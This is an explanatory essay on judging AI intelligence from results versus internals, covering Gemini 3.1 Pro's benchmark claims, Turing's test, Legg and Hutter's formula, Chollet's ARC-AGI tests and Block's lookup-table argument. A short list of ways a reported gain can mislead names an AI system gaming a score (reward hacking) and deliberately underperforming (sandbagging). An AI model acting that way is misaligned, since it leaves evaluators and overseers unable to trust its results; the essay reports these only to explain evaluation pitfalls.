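# Measuring the intelligence of an AI system: by what it achieves or by what happens inside it

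## What is being measured, and the two kinds of evidence

People can judge how intelligent an AI system is from two kinds of evidence. The first is what the system achieves, such as its answers to test questions, the programs it writes and the work it finishes. The second is what happens inside it, meaning the numbers it learned in training and the computation that leads to an answer. Large contracts already depend on such judgements. Microsoft and OpenAI's revised agreement of October 2025 provides for a panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI entirely by results, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

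### A model twice as good as the last

In February 2026 Google released the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, reported a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and described this as "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro", the model Google had released the previous November. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Its tasks are puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few example pairs of grids, finds the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People made all the puzzles, and each has its own logic. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the benchmark, the puzzles need no language and no knowledge beyond ideas that children typically acquire before age four, such as what an object is.

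Suppose an outsider wants to know whether the new model really is twice as good. The easiest thing to ask for is more results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card (a technical summary that a developer publishes with a model), sets the two models side by side on many benchmarks, among them these:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Finding the rule behind a grid puzzle | 31.1% | 77.1% |
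| APEX-Agents | Long professional tasks | 18.4% | 33.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Academic questions | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| MRCR v2, one million tokens | Finding items in a very long text | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions that combine text and images | 81.0% | 80.5% |

"Twice as good" is true of one test, the puzzle benchmark, which Google picked. The score there rose by a factor of about 2.5, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, verified it. The score on the science questions could not double because the older model already answered 91.9% of them correctly, but the error rate fell from 8.1% to 5.7%. The new model did not improve on two of the six benchmarks. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the research group Epoch AI, which merges many benchmarks into one index, scores the new model at 156 and Google's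 November model at 153.

Epoch AI lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as a model with closed weights, which means the public can send it questions and read its answers but cannot obtain the network. Its model card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for details of architecture, training data and hardware. Anyone outside Google who doubts the claim cannot inspect the model's internals and must rely almost entirely on its results.

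### Performance, ability and intelligence

Within a few lines of its announcement, Google reports a score, treats it as a measure of reasoning, and presents the model as "upgraded core intelligence". These are different kinds of claim. The score measures performance, which is what a system did on one occasion, with particular tasks and settings. Reasoning is an ability, which is what a system could do under suitable conditions, whether or not it did so on that occasion. Intelligence is broader and concerns how many abilities a system has and how readily it picks up new ones. Researchers have proposed rival formal definitions of it.

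In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished performance from the underlying ability, which he called "competence". *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the distinction with two students. One passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, and the other knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. A score can therefore overstate or understate ability, but according to the paper, researchers who study language models almost always guard only against scores that overstate it.

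Many evaluators now use the definition in Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), which says that a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, explains what the definition excludes. Requiring reliability excludes lucky successes. A further requirement, that success not be a coincidence, excludes memorised answers and tricks. Requiring suitable conditions keeps a failure from counting as inability when something irrelevant got in the way.

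Tests of an ability often include obstacles unrelated to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a base model (one trained only to continue text) taking a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker can keep track of what somebody else wrongly believes. The model may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings. Comparisons with people can be unfair for a similar reason, since human participants may get instructions and practice trials that the model doesn't.

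Not everyone accepts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to machines. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so a failure is a failure of competence. The view has some appeal, since a network does not get nervous or tired. But rewording a prompt can change a network's score while its weights stay the same. If each answer directly reflected ability, the network would have to gain and lose the ability as the wording changed.

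A narrow system such as a chess program can be judged by how often it wins. A general model will meet tasks that nobody tested, and predicting how well it will do on them requires a judgement about its abilities. Evaluators cannot observe an ability directly. They see performance on tasks that draw on several abilities at once, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that they have to infer the one they care about from many varied tasks. A grid puzzle, for example, may draw on reasoning, the ability to read a picture presented as rows of numbers, and familiarity with that type of puzzle. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is named after. Google's inference from a puzzle score to "reasoning performance" depends on the puzzle's construct validity.

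### What there is to inspect

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It computes the probabilities with a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that use billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

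At the start of training the weights are random and so are the predictions. The training program shows the network a passage, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually followed, and computes a penalty, the loss. For a passage of N tokens this is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it).

If the network gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9, it adds 0.11. The program then works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next passage. Developers usually follow this with further training that rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks. No one writes the rules by which the finished network will answer, and everything it has learned is stored in its weights.

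The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the network uses them to compute a new set of values, called activations, for each input. Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can go back through these checkpoints to see when an ability appeared.

A test score usually depends on more than the network. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and it can change a score considerably. Google DeepMind's table includes OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line programming tasks. The model scored 64.7% in the harness that Google used for every model and 77.3% in OpenAI's own. ARC Prize (2025) verified a system by Poetiq that wraps Gemini 3 Pro in software for repeatedly revising its answers. This raised the score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31%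 to 54%, halfway to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, without changing the model's weights. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

Published tables do not always separate results that differ in these ways. Business Standard's *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos* compared figures from three developers and found that two had reported Humanity's Last Exam scores with tools and the third, Sakana AI, without. Sakana's Fugu is also a system rather than a single model, and sends each task to whichever of several other models is best suited to it.

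### Evidence from results and evidence from inside

Evidence from results is what a system outputs or accomplishes, whatever goes on inside it. Evidence from inside is what researchers find in its weights, activations or training history. For example, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a simple machine that illustrates the difference between the two kinds of evidence. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in the third of its three positions. While the lamp is dark, an observer who sees only the lamp cannot tell whether the wheel is in the first position or the second. Someone who can see the wheel knows whether the next click will light the lamp, because it does so only from the second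 position. The lamp is evidence from results and the wheel is evidence from inside. Two machines with identical results now may differ in what they do next.

Looking inside a machine with only three positions is trivial. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer of 1950 had about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states. A modern network is far larger, and having its weights is far from enough to understand them.

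Some evidence is close to the border between the two kinds. The loss at the end of training scores the model's predictions, so it counts as a result, although few users want text prediction for its own sake and often only the developer knows the loss. The record of how the loss fell from checkpoint to checkpoint is training history, so it counts as internal evidence.

The amount of computing used in training is also part of the history, but it is a poor guide to ability because it measures what the developer put in, not what the network learned. The amount used to answer belongs next to the score because it is one of the conditions of the result. ARC Prize found that on one puzzle Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Google's slower Deep Think system used 138,000. Google's doubled score does not seem to have come from using much more computing to answer. *Gemini Takes the Lead*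 puts Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost at $0.96 a puzzle, little more than its predecessor's $0.81, and reports that on another group of tests the new model scored higher with roughly the same number of tokens.

Written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, is output and so counts as a result, even though it looks like a view of the inside. It can carry more information than a score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how two models played a set of unfamiliar games. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step which action rotated a container, and by its sixth which action dipped it in paint. It never combined the two findings, and it scored 0%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the analysis covered 160 replays with their reasoning. Interpreting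 written reasoning takes human judgement. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) looked at the rules that people and models stated for ARC-style puzzles, and its research team had to classify them by hand because it had no objective method.

A model's description of itself is also output, not an observation of what happens inside the model. If the output includes a claim that the model solved a sum by carrying the one, or that it is smarter than its predecessor, someone would have to check the first claim against the model's activations and the second against test scores before giving either much weight.

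### Turing's choice

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) became famous for a test that ignores what happens inside the machine. Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" and declined to define its terms, because a definition based on ordinary usage would amount to an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to decide which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Copeland (2004) notes in *The Essential Turing* that a restricted form of the test appeared in Turing's earlier paper *Intelligent Machinery*.

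The typed messages keep appearance and voice from influencing the verdict, but they also hide the mechanism. Turing accepted this because he explicitly wanted to include machines that were developed by experiment and whose builders could not satisfactorily explain how they worked. That describes a trained network reasonably well.

Turing also raised an objection to the imitation game that he called very strong. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but lose because it does it so differently from a person. He answered that this need not trouble anyone if a machine wins. Winning therefore counts in a machine's favor, but losing proves little.

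It is less clear what success would show. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and replies 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing does not comment on the error, but a machine in this game has good reason to make it, because fast, faultless arithmetic would give it away. The game rewards resemblance to a person, which only partly overlaps with ability. Turing also knew that some facts about a machine cannot be seen from outside. He noted that observers normally cannot tell whether a computer contains a random element, because choices based on the digits of π can produce a similar effect. Later critics developed this point by imagining a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic stored table.

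OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, an event that Scientific American says barely made the news. By then developers were reporting progress as benchmark scores. Like the Turing test, benchmarks judge a system by its results, but they don't use an interrogator.

### Four ways a reported gain can mislead

A reported gain is a difference between two scores, so a fault in either of them can create it, inflate it or hide it.

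- The test leaked: the training data contained test material (contamination), as ARC Prize suspected when Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' correct colour code, which nothing in its instructions had mentioned.
- The system gamed the score: it earned points without doing the task that the score is meant to measure (reward hacking).
- The report was selective or wrong: thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called OpenAI's launch charts for a later model "as always somewhat selected".
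- The system held back: it deliberately performed below its ability (sandbagging), which hides a gain if the new model does it and invents one if only the old model did.

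## Intelligence defined by results

Turing set aside the question of what intelligence is, but later researchers looked for a definition exact enough to write as a formula. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed the common features of expert definitions into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent's score under their formula depends only on what it achieves, however it works inside.

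### A score summed over every environment

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Chess and exams fit the same scheme. The agent needs no language because it can learn the goal from the rewards.

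The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long random string has no program much shorter than itself.
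- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour simple environments because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, as part of intelligence. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well under this weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

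The formula gives narrow systems low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a high reward in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

Suppose, to keep the sum short, that only three environments existed:

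| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Third | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/16 + 0.1/64, or about 0.233. Agent B scores 0.5/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/64, or about 0.195. A scores higher, although B earns more in two of the three environments and has a plain average about twice as high.

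Swapping the first two complexities, so that the first environment takes 4 bits and the second takes 2, lowers A's score to 0.083 and raises B's to 0.270, even though both agents earn exactly what they earned before.

### The choice of reference machine

Such a swap can happen because the shortest program for an environment depends on the computer it is written for, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. If that machine works like a programming language with built-in commands for lists, environments made of lists have short programs and so get large weights. If it works like a language for logical rules, the large weights go to environments with a logical structure.

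Changing the reference machine provably changes an environment's complexity by no more than the length of a fixed translation program. This is because a universal machine, one that can run any program, can simulate any other machine using such a translator. The difference is negligible for the complexity of a very long string. But complexity is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a ten-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

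Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect could be. They examined AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. In one possible environment, AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever, while any other first move leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, and AIXI scores almost nothing on that machine.

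Leike and Hutter used the same method in reverse, giving a large weight to an environment that cuts off all reward as soon as an agent departs from a chosen policy. That policy can then score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if it consists of doing nothing. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines in their proofs are unnatural. An obvious repair is to allow only natural ones, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how short a program they need to imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution.

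### Random programs as a test

No computer can calculate the exact score. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those never stop, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. There are also infinitely many environments to test.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating complexity by generating random programs and using each one as an environment. The programs were in BF, a language with eight commands, to which they added one for randomness. Every extra bit halves the chance that a program comes up, so simple environments appear more often, roughly as the formula requires, and a plain average of an agent's rewards estimates the weighted sum. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. One bit in each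 program determined whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, from a random one to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order they had expected. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI did less well against the others because it was slow to learn. Minor changes to the reference machine, such as a larger set of symbols, did not change the overall pattern of results.

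The experiment suggests that an ordinary reference machine need not produce the absurd rankings that are possible in theory. But the researchers used only one such machine, and all six agents were small learning programs. The order they expected also reflected their own opinion of which agents were smarter. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

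People may not do well on such a test. Legg and Veness found that many of the programs they had generated with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. They also describe a related test, by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. They suspect that the random patterns in that test suited algorithms. Legg and Hutter had also wondered whether humans would score much higher than some machine-learning programs.

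### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, rejects a universal scale of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that human intelligence is broad but still specialised. People are remarkably good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but the human body is not suited to the surface of Venus. Researchers have to say which tasks count before they measure intelligence, and Chollet thinks the tasks people face are the only range they can meaningfully assess at present.

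Leike and Hutter's proof supports him on this point. If changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking, choosing a machine is a less open way of choosing which tasks matter.

Chollet also denies that skill is intelligence. Suppose an engineer studies one task from an intelligence test and writes a program that solves it. The program performs well because of the engineer's intelligence, not its own. A program trained on data may also be skilled without being intelligent. Chollet describes a lookup table that stores situations from a video game with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, yet it would generalise no better than before. In his view, developers can therefore increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge or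 by adding training data.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks, allowing for how far each task differs from what the system already knows. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same score in a new game, one after 100 rounds of practice and the other after ten million, his definition makes the first far more intelligent, even though their final scores are equal.

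Legg and Hutter decided against including how efficiently an agent uses resources such as computing. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. The example is an argument against counting the size of a brain or computer, but not against counting experience. Legg and Hutter's measure favours agents that learn quickly, because rewards missed while learning lower the total. The two definitions differ most over what happened before the test. Legg and Hutter start counting when the agent enters an environment, whereas Chollet also counts the knowledge and experience it already has.

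An evaluator cannot apply Chollet's measure from results alone, because a high score on a supposedly new task may come from efficient learning or from long practice on similar tasks. To tell which, the evaluator has to know what knowledge the developers built in and what they trained the system on. Training history is evidence from inside the system, and outsiders do not have it for a closed model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

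*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to limit how much prior knowledge and experience help, since nobody can measure either directly. The grid puzzles require very little knowledge, the ones used for official scores are private, and each is meant to be unlike anything on the web. A solver usually gets three to five examples and two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

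An advertised human score of 100% describes what a group of people can solve between them. For version 2, the grid puzzles that Google cited, ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and kept puzzles that people had solved. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average participant solved 60% of the puzzles. On version 1, from 2019, the average online worker solved 77% of a public set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 77% on version 2 is therefore below the group's but may well be above a typical person's.

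Version 1 remained unsolved for years. In 2020 the best entry in a public competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 competition the top open-source system reached 53.5% by continuing to train while it worked on the test. By early 2026 Vahdati and colleagues had reported a score of 96% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

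The rise took about a year on version 2, which was released in March 2025. The winner of that year's competition reached 24% with a small model and limited computing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, its successor Opus 4.6 scored 68.8%, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle. Some of these gains relied on much more computing than the competition allowed, so the commercial and competition scores are not directly comparable.

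It is uncertain how much of the rise was better learning in Chollet's sense. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on version 3, explains how a developer could get round the safeguards without seeing any private puzzles. A model generates new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeated often enough, this produces millions of puzzles that cover the range so densely that the model has little left to learn during the test, which makes it a larger version of Chollet's lookup table. The Foundation suspects that this happened, whether by accident or design, and cites the fact that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour code without being told it.

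Results from very small systems also raise doubts about the benchmark. Vahdati and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights that trains on each puzzle separately and solves between 20% and 34% of version 1. That is impressive by Chollet's standard, since the network starts with almost no knowledge, but it is specialized for grid puzzles and nobody would call it generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

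Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most a handful of keys and a way to select a cell. It receives no instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. To check that no level could be won by luck, the designers had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps, and accepted a game only if the program never got past any level except the introductory one. They also tried to write one short program that solved two different games, because success would mean the games were probably too similar.

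The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. A player who tries everything blindly will use more actions than one who quickly works out the rules. This comes closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions because it counts experience gained during the test, though it still leaves out experience from training. The paper also does not count reasoning steps or calls to other software as actions, so a system can do any amount of computing between two key presses without lowering its score.

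According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra received two scores on the same day in September: 62.7% in a standard harness that does not favour any developer, and 99.9% in a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the text it can take into account at each step.

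ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score when it compares models, which is sensible for judging the network itself. Someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's software may care more about the 99.9%. In Chollet's view, a harness can contain prior knowledge, and credit for that knowledge belongs partly to the engineers. The 37-point gap does not show how much of it was specific to the games. Neither score shows whether the rise since March came from faster learning or from training on similar games. Finding out would require examining Astra's training data.

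### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that seemed important or difficult to their designers, rather than tasks derived from a definition of intelligence. Analysts then need a way to combine the results. A plain average works badly because models rarely have scores on all the same tests, and an extra point on an easy test may mean less than one on a hard test.

Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assigns one number to each model, its capability C, and two numbers to each benchmark, its difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

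score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With an illustrative slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model 20 points above it should score 88%. A computer searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can share a scale, as long as results from other models link those tests. A benchmark that every model finds easy gets a low difficulty, and success on it does little to separate the best models.

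The scale has no natural zero, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Differences between scores are therefore meaningful but ratios are not, so the index can't justify calling one model "twice as good" as another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a much higher puzzle score than its predecessor, is three points above it on the index. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts Astra at 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier.

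Like Legg and Hutter's sum, the index depends on a choice of tasks. If Epoch AI replaced its programming tests with tests of spoken conversation, the order of the models might change. The single number also hides uneven abilities. A model strong in mathematics and weak in everything else can receive the same score as one that is fairly good at everything.

### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a model performs, instead of intelligence. They compared models' ARC-AGI scores with their standing on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences, and found that a model that did better on one did not necessarily do better on the other. ARC-AGI scores were also a poor guide to performance on everyday tasks such as answering questions and writing code. These results are a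 reason not to treat ARC-AGI as a summary of everything a model can do, although popularity with users is not an obvious standard of intelligence either.

In their main argument, Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions that are often made together. Generality is the assumption that a system should do many things well, stability that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and realism that a hidden property called intelligence explains success. They want to keep generality and drop the other two. They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for all three sports. The second trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands.

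The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden property, but not that the other approaches fail in general. The first robot succeeds at polo because its engineer trained it for polo, and the last engineer fails because of an incompatibility that the story assumes. Whether the tasks people give AI systems conflict in this way is an empirical question.

Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a model's average performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q, which specifies how often each kind of task comes up. This closely resembles Legg and Hutter's formula, with Q in place of the weights 2^(−K(μ)). Choosing a different Q would therefore still reverse the ranking of agents A and B. One advantage of Q is that an evaluator can base it on the tasks users actually have, but then the result describes usefulness to those users.

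Dhar and colleagues also point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty and plot each system's success rate as a curve. From the curve they compute a spread S, which is large when successes are scattered over a wide range of difficulty, and define generality as 1/S. A system that solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it counts as more general than one with scattered successes.

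Generality can be badly misleading on its own. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none above has a spread of the square root of 1/12 and a generality of about 3.5. A stronger system that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none above has a spread of the square root of 64/12 and a generality of only about 0.43. The stronger system can do everything the weaker one can and more, but its generality is one-eighth as high. Generality is useful for describing how a system's successes are distributed across difficulty levels, but it needs to be reported with a measure of how difficult a task the system can solve.

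The assumption of a hidden property is also harder to avoid than Dhar and colleagues suggest. In their notation, realism means that a function specific to each task turns a model's hidden property into its performance. Epoch AI's equation has this form, with C as the hidden property. One can use C as a summary without believing that anything inside the model corresponds to it, but people usually want a measure to predict how a system will do on untested tasks. Dhar and colleagues offer a theorem that testing on many tasks gives stronger guarantees about new tasks from the same distribution, Q. For tasks outside Q, a past average supports a prediction only if the old and new tasks draw on something in common.

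## Whether equal results mean equal intelligence

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, two agents that earn the same rewards in every environment are equally intelligent, however differently they work inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argued against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He described a machine that could converse as sensibly as a person but, in his view, would have no intelligence at all. By intelligence he meant the possession of thought or reason, not the quality that one person has more of than another, so his argument does not rank intelligent systems.

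### A machine that looks up its replies

Block began by trying to improve on Turing's test. He thought a definition of intelligence should not depend on human judges, because they may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style and are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so she could talk privately to a program he had written. The program was about 200 lines long and imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him.

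Block replaced the judge with a definition: intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" because an intelligent being might be paralysed, or might choose to act stupid. He then argued that even this definition fails:

1. A machine could converse sensibly by looking up every reply in a stored table.
2. That machine would have no intelligence of its own.
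3. So whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

The machine is possible in principle because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of hour-long conversations is also finite. A very large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine replies only by searching this list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

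A table recorded last year would not contain a good answer to a question about today's news. Block replied that ignorance of the news is compatible with intelligence, so the programmers could fill the table with the answers of a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years.

### The size of the table

There are 10,000^1,000, or 10^4000, possible strings of 1,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but the number of meaningful conversations is still enormous. Block considered an estimate based on 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words each, which allows 10^1500 conversations in a test of 100 sentences.

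The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that philosophers should take such numbers seriously. His field, computational complexity, studies how the time and memory a task needs grow with its size. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Doubling the conversation to 2,000 words squares the number of strings, to 10^8000, whereas a person does not need a bigger brain to talk for twice as long.

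Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, used this growth to work out how long a test must be to rule out a lookup table. He first considered how a sample of conversations can reveal a general capacity. Suppose 75% of the darts thrown at random at a board land in its red region. After four darts the region might still be small, but after hundreds it almost certainly covers more than half the board. Similarly, suppose a machine can reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations. Its chance of succeeding in 75% of k randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

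A table that covers half of all possible conversations needs storage that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimated that the universe could store at most 10^184 bits, and rounded this up to 10^200, or roughly 2^670, to be safe. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a table the size of the universe would run out of room after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, a conversation of 800 words would exceed the table's capacity.

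The same arithmetic shows that a language model cannot be Block's machine. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or roughly 2^44, and would run out of room for a complete table after about nine words.

Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge may raise any topic, so a model could still memorise the questions that people are likely to ask. He warned about rigged demonstrations, which impress spectators because the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine can handle. For a benchmark with 500 fixed questions, a model needs a table of only 500 answers. Block also suggested a hybrid that combines a small table with tricks like Weizenbaum's. It might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things during a long test. Shieber accepts that his argument rules out memorisation but leaves open whether some other unintelligent method could pass.

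### Why Block thinks the size does not matter

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception refutes such a claim. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better definition.

He also speculated that the machine might be physically possible, since the table might fit into a space the size of a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber answered that modern physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides. This undermines the speculation, but Shieber agreed that the logical point stands.

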